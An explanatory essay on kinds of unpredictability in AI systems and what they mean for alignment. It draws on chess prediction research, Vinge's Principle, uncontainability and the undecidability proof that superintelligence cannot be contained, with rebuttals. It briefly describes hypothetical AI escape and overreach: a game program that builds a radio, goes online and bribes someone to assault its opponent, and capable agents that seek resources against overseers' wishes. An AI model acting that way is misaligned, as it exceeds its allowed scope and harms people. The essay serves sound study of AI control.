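# Kinds of unpredictability in advanced AI behaviour and what each means for alignment

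## What it means to predict an AI system

An AI system is unpredictable when people cannot tell in advance what it will do or what will result from running it. People have worried about this since the first digital computers, and it is now a standing concern in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The concern is partly practical, since a company that releases a chatbot would like to know beforehand how it will answer a request for help with a crime. There is also a theoretical concern. Mathematicians have proved that no single method can answer certain questions about every program, and some writers have concluded that nobody could ever know a very capable system to be safe. These worries have different causes, and a system that is unpredictable in one sense may be easy to predict in another.

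Much of the interest in predicting AI systems comes from the problem of alignment, the match between what a system is trying to do and what the people responsible for it want. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, adds that the machine should try to do what we want, or what we ought to want. A system's objective is the goal it selects its actions to achieve. The designers may have written the objective down, or training may have produced one that differs from what they intended. A system's policy is the rule that gives its action in each situation. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* takes the term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, where a policy is a mapping from states to actions. A program can store its policy as an explicit table, but more often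 the policy is implicit in the code or in the numbers that training has set.

The intended policy is the one a system would follow if it did exactly what its designers' stated objective or procedure requires. A person can write out this policy for noughts and crosses in an afternoon, but nobody can write it out for chess, even though the objective, checkmate, is easy to state.

The overseer is the person, group or program that has to judge whether a system is safe to run. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, describe this judgement in terms of a target set, the set of acceptable outcomes. The set can be as broad as "humanity survives" or as narrow as "the system does not lie to its operators". The prediction problem, as they call it, is to tell in advance whether running a given system leads to outcomes in the set. They accept that safety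 does not require a forecast of every output, but they hold that alignment presupposes some kind of prediction, a claim other writers dispute.

### Four choices behind every prediction

Whether an AI system is predictable depends on who is predicting, what information and computing time they have, what they are predicting, and how accurate the prediction must be. Changing any one of these can change the answer.

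*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper by researchers in Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, builds these choices into a formula. Let *v* be some measurable result of using a system, such as whether its answer was correct or its conduct safe. Let $F_b$ be a family of predictors with a budget *b*, which caps their data, memory, computing power and so on. Each predictor $\hat{p}$ assigns probabilities to the possible results, and a scoring rule *S* penalises it according to how far those probabilities were from what happened. The unpredictability of the system is then

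$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in F_b} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,S(\hat{p}, v)\,]$$

or, in words, the average penalty that the best predictor within the budget still incurs. *Q* has no value at all until someone names the family, the budget and the result of interest.

The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all of which score 62.5% on average. One does worse as the road gets more winding and another as the fog gets thicker, so a simple curve with a single variable predicts the performance of each well. Two more need both variables, and the last two seem to follow no simple pattern in windingness and fog. A passenger who knows only the average would have no reason to prefer any of the six, but if she can check the road and the weather before setting out, she would much rather have one of the first two, because she can stay at home on the bad days.

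Some of a forecaster's penalty may be unavoidable, whatever resources the forecaster has. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.7 on every toss and still incurs an average penalty of 0.21 on the Brier score, a common rule that squares the error. A forecaster who ignores the bias and says 0.5 incurs 0.25, so knowing the bias exactly lowers the average penalty by only 0.04.

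A system can have a low *Q* and still perform badly. A car that crashes on every trip, for example, is perfectly predictable. The paper therefore looks for a balance between predictability and expected performance.

The predictor can be a person, the system itself, or a separate model that has learned from the system's past results. Prediction can also happen at different times. A user who doesn't ask a chatbot a question because it will probably answer badly is predicting before the system runs. A content filter acts after the output exists but before it reaches anyone. This is easier, at least for safety, but it may be too late if producing the output was already expensive or dangerous.

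Predicting a system can depend more on what information an observer has than on their skill. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, the program replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Someone who had the text of the program would need only to do a long piece of arithmetic.

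### One chess engine, five predictions

The third choice, what the prediction is about, causes the most confusion. Take a small chess engine that looks some fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it finds, and plays the move that leads to the best score, with a random number to break ties. An amateur sits down to play it. There are at least five things she might try to predict:

- The next action, here a single move. She will often be wrong. If she could name the engine's move every time, she could play as well as it does by copying, an argument that goes by the name of Vinge's Principle.
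- The whole sequence of actions. This is harder still, since each move depends on her own replies and one early mistake spoils the rest of the forecast.
- Whether the outcome lies in the target set. If the set is "the engine wins", she can say yes before the first move and be right nearly every time.
- The objective. The programmer wrote the scoring rule, so anybody who reads the code knows what the engine is playing for. With a trained system, there may be no such line of code to read.
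- The frequency of a behaviour over many runs. After a few hundred games she may know quite well how often the engine opens with the king's pawn, and still not know what it will do in the next one.

So an observer can't predict the engine's moves but can predict the result with near certainty. It is also easy to build a program whose moves are predictable but whose results are not. If a program always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order, a child could work out each move, but it would be hard to predict whether the program would beat a beginner.

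Good probabilities for each move in a game do not add up to a good prediction of who will win, at least for a predictor with limited time to think. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, and an invented rival, RandomBlue. At each turn, a human player writes down her probabilities for Deep Blue's move, and RandomBlue draws its move at random from that list. Her probabilities for the next move are the same for both programs, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A strange move from Deep Blue makes her more pessimistic, since it has probably found something she missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is most likely a blunder. Her prediction of the result depends on her belief that Deep Blue chooses its moves for their effect, and her list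 of probabilities does not contain that information.

Writers who don't distinguish predicting a system's actions from predicting their outcomes can claim more than they have argued for. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as the inability to predict, precisely and consistently, which specific actions a system will take, even for someone who knows its final goals. This definition concerns actions and uses the strictest standard of accuracy; Yampolskiy allows that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. He then concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. That conclusion is about outcomes, so it needs a further premise connecting them to unpredictable actions. In one of Yampolskiy's own examples, Deep Blue's developers knew it would try to win even though they could not predict which move it would make.

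### Explanation and proof

A system is unexplainable when nobody can give a usable account of its decision after the fact. It is unverifiable when nobody can prove that it has a certain property. Both problems often occur alongside unpredictability, but either can occur without it.

If a delivery robot fails to arrive with a parcel, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* separates the question of why it failed from the question of whether anyone could have predicted the failure. An engineer may work out the cause from the logs and still be no better at forecasting the next failure. People may also be able to predict a system's behaviour without understanding how it works. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, yet able to some extent to predict its behaviour.

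A proof requires more certainty than a prediction, but it can leave a system's specific behaviour open. A program that has given the right answer a million times will probably answer the next question correctly, even if nobody has proved that it will. A programmer might prove that a chess engine never makes an illegal move without knowing which legal move it will choose. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) note that formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, is already used in safety-critical applications such as train scheduling, but only for highly restricted classes of programs. They also explain that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Anyone can still predict whether many particular programs will stop.

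### Facts of the world and facts of logic

Someone predicting a system may be uncertain because she lacks an observation or because she has not done a calculation. *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, illustrates the difference with a computer whose algorithm the observer knows. She has to see the coin if the output depends on a coin toss, but if the output is a digit of π, she can reduce her uncertainty by thinking alone. In the second case, called logical uncertainty, the program and its input already determine the answer, but she has not worked it out. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Standard probability theory cannot represent it, since an ideal reasoner in that theory already knows everything that follows from what she knows.

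*It's all in your head* (2026) uses a similar program, one that prints either 0 or 1, to show what an observer can learn from repeated runs. If the program computes the 10,000th binary digit of π, it prints the same digit every time, so she can predict every later run after seeing one. If it draws on a source of randomness, the output varies, and she learns very little from a single run. But over many runs she may learn the long-run frequency *f* with which it prints 1. If she knows nothing else that distinguishes one run from another, *f* is also the probability she should give to a 1 on the next run.

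Before the first run, the two programs look alike to an observer who knows nothing of how they work. Real AI systems usually involve both physical and logical uncertainty. A chatbot typically uses random numbers to pick its words, so its overseer can hope to forecast how often it gives a dangerous answer, but not whether it will give one this time. If the chess engine's random tie-breaker is removed, however, someone who has the code and can see the board has only logical uncertainty about its next move.

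### Turing, Wiener and Vinge

Turing described logical uncertainty in 1950, before it had that name, while answering the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough to decide what to expect of them, or had calculated hastily and carelessly. He traced the objection to a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that as soon as a mind has a fact, it also has all the fact's consequences. Even a simple machine could surprise him if it ran through more steps than he had the patience to work out.

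In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that reviewed the record of past games and changed the weight they gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them, with tactics that could be quite unforeseen, although they remained clumsy in the endgame. Wiener granted that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but he feared they might understand it only after it had finished its task, too late to stop it. He also saw that the machine could have the wrong objective. A machine that learned strategy from a war game whose rules of victory did not match what the country wanted might win on points at the cost of national survival.

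Vernor Vinge came to the question as a science fiction writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!", about amplified intelligence, appeared in the magazine *Analog* in 1966, as he recalled in an interview with Strange Horizons. He wanted to follow it with a story about the first amplified human being. In a recollection that Arbital reproduces, the editor John Campbell rejected an attempt at something similar with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Unlike Turing, Vinge could not have solved his problem with more calculation, because he lacked the ability that the character was supposed to have. In his essay *Technological Singularity*, first given as a talk in 1993, he wrote that science fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". A novelist's task is unusually hard, though, because he must supply the character's exact words and actions, while an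 overseer might be satisfied with predicting the outcome.

Training has since become a separate source of unpredictability. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, lists it among several ways in which AI is unpredictable and describes it as particularly important for safety, because even the types of things a system can do may surprise its developers.

The literature describes five sources of unpredictability. A system may be more capable than its predictor. A question about its behaviour may be undecidable, which means that no single algorithm correctly answers every question of that type. The answer may exist, but there may be no practical way to find it that is much shorter than running the program. The designers may know the objective exactly but be unable to work out the policy that follows from it. Finally, training may produce a system that behaves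 in ways its designers did not foresee.

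## Unpredictability that comes from greater ability

If the amateur could always name the engine's next move, she could play as well as it does. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends this reasoning to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who writes a superhuman chess program therefore gives up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid".

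That qualification matters because the argument concerns what a player can work out in her own head during a game. It assumes very little else, and would apply just as well to a human grandmaster as to a computer.

### Two attempts at a proof

Yampolskiy turned the argument into a proof about superintelligence, by which he means a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. By definition nobody is, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. He proposes measuring surprise by comparing the predictor's beliefs before and after seeing what the system does.

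The proof shows only that there is at least one decision a person can't predict. Suppose the engine beats the amateur in a 40-move game because of two moves she would never have found. She may have predicted the other 38, a success rate of 95%, and still lost. The proof allows any success rate below 100%.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Kuhn, in *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, wanted an argument that would cover gradual improvement as well as a finished superintelligence. They start from the claim that an agent can't act well for long in a complex environment without a good model of it, and that more intelligent agents have better models. The agent uses its model to estimate the value of each possible action, meaning the total reward it can expect to follow. In simplified form, an agent A with model *M*, in state *s*, takes the action

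$$a^* = \arg\max_a V_M(s, a)$$

where $V_M(s,a)$ is the value that the model leads A to expect from action *a*. To predict A's behaviour, they argue, another agent B has to capture A's model. If B is less intelligent, its own model is worse, so a less accurate model would have to predict a more accurate one accurately. They take this to be a contradiction. On their account, prediction gets harder with every gain in A's intelligence, and once A is far enough ahead of B it becomes impossible.

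### What the proofs leave open

A reader commenting on Arbital's entry pointed out that someone who has Deep Blue's code can compute its move with pencil and paper. If the program examines 100 million positions a second and she needs one second for each, she will take more than three years to reproduce one second of its search, but she will get the right move. The reader concluded that if intelligence means what somebody can do with unlimited time, Deep Blue is no more intelligent than a patient clerk, and Vinge's Principle doesn't apply to it. If speed is part of intelligence, the principle does apply, but only when time is short. Yampolskiy's proof has the same gap, since "smarter than any person" doesn't specify how long the person may take. In practice an overseer usually has little time, and a prediction that arrives years after the move doesn't help her.

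An amateur can also predict the engine's moves perfectly, without understanding them, by running a second copy on her laptop from the same position with the same random numbers. But the copy only gives her the next move, and she still has to judge for herself whether that move leads anywhere bad. If the system acts in the outside world, the copy also needs the same inputs, which nobody has until the situation arises.

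The world-model argument has a further weakness, because an observer with a worse model of the world can still predict the agent well. If a hiker who knows no botany watches a botanist walk past the same kind of red berry ten times without picking any, she can predict that he will leave the berries on the next bush too. In terms of the formula, she only needs to know which action has the highest value, and she can get that right with any of a great many models, including very crude ones.

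Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Kuhn consider a related objection, that B might make up for its less accurate model by being simpler or faster. They reply that complex environments put pressure on every agent to be quick and economical, that the more intelligent agent has probably faced more of this pressure, and that artificial neural networks are already much faster than people. They grant that an exception is conceivable but think it implausible in practice. They may be right, but if an exception is conceivable, there is no contradiction, and the argument becomes one about likelihood instead of a proof.

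The hiker's method has a limit that doesn't come from her knowing less than the botanist. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an observer who sees an AI's actions and their results, but not how the environment works or the AI's internal model. In one example, two causal models fit everything the observer has seen equally well. When someone then intervenes to set one variable to a fixed value, the best decision is 1 under the first model and 0 under the second, so the observer can't tell which the AI will choose. Similarly, the botanist may be leaving the berries alone because they are poisonous or because they aren't ripe yet. Those explanations lead to different predictions for a month later, and even an observer far cleverer than the botanist couldn't tell which was right from the same ten bushes.

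### Measurements from chess

Chess researchers usually measure how well a program predicts human moves by its move-matching accuracy, which is how often the program, given a position from a real game, names the move the player made. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced a family of such programs called Maia, explains that players differ in strength because they play different moves, so no single set of predictions can be right for everybody. The aim was therefore a series of models, each most accurate for players at one level and less accurate for players above or below it.

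*Maia-2* (2024) tested two of the earlier models, Maia 1100 and Maia 1900, whose names give the rating of the players they imitate. Both predicted moves reasonably well at their own level and substantially worse outside it. A mismatch in either direction therefore seems to matter, because the 1900 model should have had little trouble with weaker players if greater ability were all that made a player hard to predict. However, each of these models imitates players of only one level, and a strong player trying to guess a weaker player's move might do better. The newer Maia-2 model, which uses both players' ratings, predicted moves more accurately than the two older models at almost every combination of ratings.

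A program can predict a chess player's moves without working out which moves are good. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used n-gram models, which predict the next move from the few moves before it, based on past games by players in a given skill group. These models improved on a benchmark's accuracy by up to 39.1%. Their accuracy fell at around the 50th half-move, in the middle game, perhaps because few games still follow a familiar path by then.

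Including opening moves in a test can make a program look better at predicting chess moves than it is. *Chessformer* (2026), which presents the third version of Maia, leaves out the first ten moves of each game because a program can easily memorise them. It also leaves out all positions from the point where a player first has less than 30 seconds left, because hurried moves are noisier. A weak player with a good memory could also predict a champion's opening moves without being able to match the champion's play afterwards.

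None of these experiments had weaker players predict a superhuman engine's moves, so they don't show how often an amateur would predict Deep Blue's moves correctly. They do support the objection that predicting a player and playing well are different skills.

A narrower form of Vinge's Principle still holds. If a predictor is weaker than a system in some domain, has limited time, and has no copy of the system or equally strong machine to help her, she can't correctly predict every move it makes there.

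### Predictable results

Chess ratings allow us to put numbers on the difference between predicting moves and predicting results. In the Elo system, a player rated *D* points above her opponent has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a gap of 800 points this is 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or about 0.99. Now suppose the weaker player guesses each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time, and that one guess has no bearing on the next. She will get all 40 moves of a game right less than once in a trillion games. Even if she were right 95% of the time, she would manage it in only about one game in eight.

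A character in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a 2025 short story by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an Elo difference as many small differences in skill, mostly but not perfectly aligned, weighed over the positions the two players are likely to reach. The passage appears in apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025). On this description, the figure of 0.99 is a forecast for ordinary games between the players and a poor guide to an unusual endgame that the weaker player has studied.

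In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks what it means to believe that one chess player is better than another. He imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky's own chess is too weak to tell the two apart by their moves, and he would guess the same move for both in any given position. His belief about Kasparov is that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov, and this could turn out to be false.

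His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict before he gets into the car that they will reach the airport, without knowing where in the city they are starting from. He does need to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route, and knows the streets. If any of these were false, his confidence would be misplaced.

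One commenter on the essay thought there was nothing strange about this, since any control system works the same way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C knows roughly how warm the room will be next week, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The temperature stays steady because the heating varies in response. Another commenter was also unimpressed, since a pinball reliably ends up in the hole at the bottom. A third thought Kasparov was different from a pinball, because you can work out where the ball will finish from the odds that it goes left or right at each point, but you can't tell that Kasparov will win from the odds of each of his moves.

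### Why a strange move from RandomBlue is good news

Arbital illustrates that last point with RandomBlue, an imaginary program that draws its moves from a human player's own probabilities for Deep Blue's moves. To use invented numbers, suppose that in some position she gives a 70% probability to an obvious recapture, 25% to a quiet alternative, and 5% to a queen sacrifice. She thinks either of the ordinary moves would give her opponent a 90% chance of winning. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the sacrifice works for some reason she can't see, in which case her opponent will win 99% of the time. Otherwise it is a blunder, and her opponent's chance of winning falls to 20%. Deep Blue would play the sacrifice only if it worked, which is why she gives that move a 5% probability. To isolate the effect of this one move, assume that Deep Blue plays the rest of the game whichever program chooses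 the move.

If Deep Blue sacrifices its queen, she concludes that the sacrifice works and raises her estimate of Deep Blue's chances from about 90% to 99%. If RandomBlue makes the same move, she learns only which number the random generator produced, so she has no reason to think better of the sacrifice. Her estimate of RandomBlue's chances falls from 87% to about 24% (0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 20%).

Arbital explains the difference by the way Deep Blue chooses. It picks a move *z* only if

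$$EU[z] > EU[y] \quad \text{for every other move } y,$$

where *EU* is its estimate of the chance of winning. When it plays a move she thought unlikely, she therefore learns that it rated every other move lower, including the ones she thought best. RandomBlue makes no such comparison, and its mistakes add up. If every position were like this one, it would blunder on nearly 5% of its moves, and would get through 40 moves without a blunder in only about one game in seven.

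All of this depends on her limited ability to calculate. If she could calculate everything, she would know whether the sacrifice worked. Unless several moves were equally good, she would also be certain of Deep Blue's move each turn, and RandomBlue would play the same one. If she knew only the rules, she might give each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. Those probabilities would be well calibrated, since each guess would be right 5% of the time on average, but RandomBlue would choose among the legal moves with equal probability.

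### Strategies the overseer can't imagine

In chess both sides at least know the rules. Outside games, an overseer may be unable to imagine all the strategies a capable system might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes this condition. In the weaker form, the overseer would not have thought of the strategy but can see why it works once she is shown it. A person in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house might not think of running river water over nearby surfaces, but would understand the idea at once.

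*Strong uncontainability* illustrates the strong form by moving the example back to the 10th century. A person from that time would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner. Even if he hit on the exact blueprint by chance, he wouldn't expect the machine to cool anything until somebody told him how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

This is a different problem from the one in chess. The man with the blueprint knows exactly what his descendants would build, and could copy it if he had the parts, but he can't tell what it would do. An overseer in his position might read an AI system's whole plan before approving it and still not realize that it was dangerous. Predicting the system's actions would not help her, because she couldn't work out what those actions would cause.

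It is hard to say how often this would happen with advanced AI. *Strong uncontainability* gives some reasons to expect it. People in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, although humans were biologically the same in both, and there's no obvious reason to think that our generation is the first to find all the laws of nature. Human psychology is also complicated and partly unknown, and past discoveries of how to exploit it have often been surprising. But people know some domains very well. Chemists can be confident that no amount of intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. The apparent absence of alien visitors is weak evidence against things like faster-than-light travel, since their absence would be even harder to explain if such travel were possible.

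The historical comparison is suggestive, but it reflects a thousand years of accumulated experiments as well as a difference in what people could think of. A system might be much cleverer than its overseers and still lack facts that nobody can discover without a laboratory.

A system can surprise people without being more capable than they are. A program that is worse than a person overall may still find something nobody expected by searching a part of the problem that people find hard to handle. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be seen this way. So a surprising action is not good evidence of superior ability unless, as with Deep Blue, there is already reason to think the system chooses well.

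Small, closed domains are an exception. Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. She can therefore predict the result, though she may not know which of several equally good squares the player will choose. Yampolskiy (2020) also accepts in *On Controllability of AI* that a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe".

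The exception covers less than it appears to, because actual games are played in the real world. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to our own intelligence, if it is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies and its known rules don't let us easily show that something can't happen. It ranks domains by richness, from noughts and crosses as pure logic, through chess and go, up to the internet and the real world. Noughts and crosses played in the real world ranks above go as pure logic. In Arbital's hypothetical example, a noughts-and-crosses program makes its transistors act as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

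### What could be known about a superintelligence

Vinge's image of an opaque wall suggests that people can know nothing about a world with superintelligence. In one of two replies that Yampolskiy quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that some things would be fairly predictable. A superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, economic theory could be used to predict some of their behaviour. He thought more detailed predictions might be possible too, because the people who build the first superintelligence should be able to influence its values. They would probably choose from only a few values, and the world would tend to settle into whatever state best satisfied the one they picked.

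Bostrom's more detailed forecast depends on the builders giving the system the values they intend. If training produces some other objective, the short list of plausible human values no longer helps. Even if the builders succeed, an observer who knows the system's values may be unable to work out which arrangement of the world best satisfies them.

The physicist Michael Nielsen replied that it was ridiculous to say we could make no useful predictions, even if they became much less reliable. At the very least, he suggested, we could use the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities. Those exclusions hold whatever the system's goals are. If nothing can travel faster than light, a superintelligence can't either. But physics rules out very little of what an overseer worries about, since it allows both computer viruses and new diseases.

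Instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find many of the same things useful, allows more specific predictions. Arbital gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables were there to carry electrical power efficiently, even if they had no idea what the power was for. An observer can therefore be more confident about the methods a system will use than about its final goals.

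Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that an agent's final goals can be anything, but that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. He adds that these may reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible. This seems too strong, because an agent whose only goal is to be switched off by noon has little use for more energy or intelligence unless someone is trying to keep it running. The prediction is more reasonable for an agent that has lasting goals, can see that more resources would help it achieve them, and has an objective that doesn't count against acquiring those resources. If a system meets these conditions, its overseer may be able to predict that it will try to gain resources, but would not be reassured by that prediction.

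### From unpredictable actions to unsafe systems

In a 2019 paper, Yampolskiy argues that fully safe AI is impossible because its actions are unpredictable. His argument depends on a premise he mentions in passing, that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and the great majority of them are undesirable and unsafe, mostly because of side effects. Someone who can predict where a system will end up, but not how it will get there, may therefore get the outcome she wanted with disastrous side effects.

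The danger is real, but we can't infer much about how likely the system is to take a bad path from the number of bad paths, because it doesn't pick its path at random, as RandomBlue picks its moves. Most of the ways a car could move between a house and the airport go through somebody's garden, but passengers don't worry about this because the driver wants to avoid gardens as well as catch the flight. The risk therefore depends on whether the system's objective covers the side effects that people care about. If it doesn't, the system may choose a harmful path because that path is quicker, and the risk could be much higher than we would estimate by counting paths.

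Yampolskiy also argues in his 2020 paper that there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's existence is at risk, so a merely "safer" AI would not solve the problem. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. It's reasonable to demand a great deal of safety when the stakes are that high. But a system with one chance in a billion of causing a catastrophe is much safer than one with one chance in ten, and the proof from Vinge's Principle applies equally to both.

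In the same paper he remarks that controlling deterministic systems, which involve no chance, is much easier and "theoretically solvable". Yet a deterministic chess engine outplays the amateur just as much as one that breaks ties at random, and she still can't predict all its moves. If such a system can in theory be controlled, being unable to predict a system's exact actions isn't enough to make it unsafe. Yudkowsky and his co-author Marcello Herreshoff, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, suggest that people may instead be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design. The problem of how to do this is known as Vingean reflection.

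## What undecidability proves about predicting AI behaviour

If a program could read any other program and report whether running it is safe, inspecting a system's design would solve the prediction problem. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no such program can exist, and concluded that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence. The proof is short and correct, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. The proof and the conclusion both depend on a result from the 1930s about whether programs ever stop.

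### Programs that may never stop

A program that prints the number 7 finishes at once, while one that repeatedly adds 1 to a number, with no instruction to stop, runs forever. For some programs, nobody knows whether they finish. One such program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but mathematicians have been trying to prove it since the 18th century without success. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop a minute later.

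The halting problem is to find one method that takes any program and any input and correctly reports, in a finite time, whether the program will stop on that input. Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such method, and Alonzo Church reached the same result independently. *Computability and Physical Theories* (2018) gives the proof in a few lines. Suppose a programmer has such a method as a program, X. By changing a few instructions, she can turn X into a new program, P. P takes the text of any program and uses X to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. P then loops forever if X reports that the program would stop, and stops if X reports that it wouldn't. When P is given its own text, it does the opposite of what X reports about it. X is therefore wrong in either case, so a method that is always right can't exist.

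That makes the halting problem undecidable, but no single case of it can be undecidable. For the Goldbach program, either an algorithm that just prints "halts" or one that just prints "does not halt" gives the right answer, although nobody knows which. The theorem means that no routine method will ever settle every case, so some will always need new ideas.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with busy beavers, the simple machines that write the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. No algorithm can identify them for every number of states. When the paper appeared, mathematicians knew the answer only for machines with up to four states. About 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case in 2024. Some method works for any given number of states, but the methods needed become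 more complex without limit as that number grows.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that undecidability extends far beyond whether a program stops. Under Rice's theorem, a property is undecidable if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and if some programs have it and others don't. Suppose we had a method for recognizing programs that double any number they receive. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that first runs T on I and, when that finishes, doubles its own input. The new program doubles every number if T stops on I, and otherwise never produces anything. Our method would therefore solve the halting problem. A similar argument works for programs that always tell the truth or never insult anyone. The theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines, which we can check by counting.

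### The containment proof

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the same trick to harm. They begin by granting the overseer a great deal, including a precise definition of harm to humans. Let R be the superintelligence's program and D its input, which represents the state of the world. They then define two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE if it wouldn't.
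- Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns TRUE, and allows it if Harm returns FALSE.

Harm must always finish and give the correct answer. It must also determine what R would do without letting R affect the outside world, since otherwise the check itself could hurt people.

The proof then uses a two-line program, HaltHarm(T, I), whose input consists of an arbitrary program T and an input I for it:

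1. Execute T on I.
2. Execute HarmHumans().

HarmHumans() stands for any explicit routine that harms people and finishes in a finite time. The first line of HaltHarm can't harm anyone, because T only calculates and has no connection to the outside world. The second line harms people, but it runs only if the first line finishes. HaltHarm therefore causes harm exactly when T halts on I.

Now suppose that Harm exists. To find out whether T stops on I, an engineer only has to compute

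$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)).$$

T stops if the result is TRUE and runs forever if it is FALSE. This test would work for every T and I, so it would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

The proof so far concerns arbitrary programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, a program that can run any other program from a description of it. They also assume that D can include any input to such a machine and that R's language contains at least one HarmHumans() operation. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem, and that even in the best case overseers will have to accept some small rate of error.

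### One program or all programs

The paper attracted a lot of press coverage, much of it suggesting that safe AI was mathematically impossible. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), written for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, Jaime Sevilla and John Burden point out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

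Sevilla and Burden accept that a system able to run arbitrary programs as subroutines would be a harder case, but they see no reason to build one that does, because the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, and nobody calls people unpredictable in principle for that reason. They concede that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are hard to predict in practice, and regard this as a serious source of risk.

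They are right that the theorem leaves room for a proof about one program, but focusing on one program doesn't always avoid the problem. HaltHarm is a single two-line program and only its input changes, so the proof shows that no algorithm can tell, for every input, whether this one program will cause harm. An AI agent that runs code for its users could be in the same position. Suppose a user can ask it to run a program and delete a company's records when the program finishes. If the agent always obeys, no general method can tell which of these requests will lead it to delete the records.

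An overseer usually wants to know instead whether the system is safe on every input. HaltHarm is not, because some programs stop, but other universal programs can be. An interpreter that runs any code its users type but can only display text in a window is safe if text alone can't hurt anyone. Nobody has a general method for telling which of its runs will stop, but none of them can call HarmHumans(), because the interpreter has no such operation. Simulating a universal machine is therefore not enough to put a system's safety beyond proof. The result of an arbitrary calculation must also be able to determine whether the system does something harmful. In the example above, an agent that never deletes records, whatever the calculation shows, would not meet that condition.

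In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) go further than Alfonseca and colleagues. They argue that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable ways, so perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable. They recommend a variety of competing agents that keep one another in check. But undecidability does not rule out perfect alignment, because a system can be aligned even if no algorithm can establish that it is, just as Goldbach's conjecture can be true without a proof.

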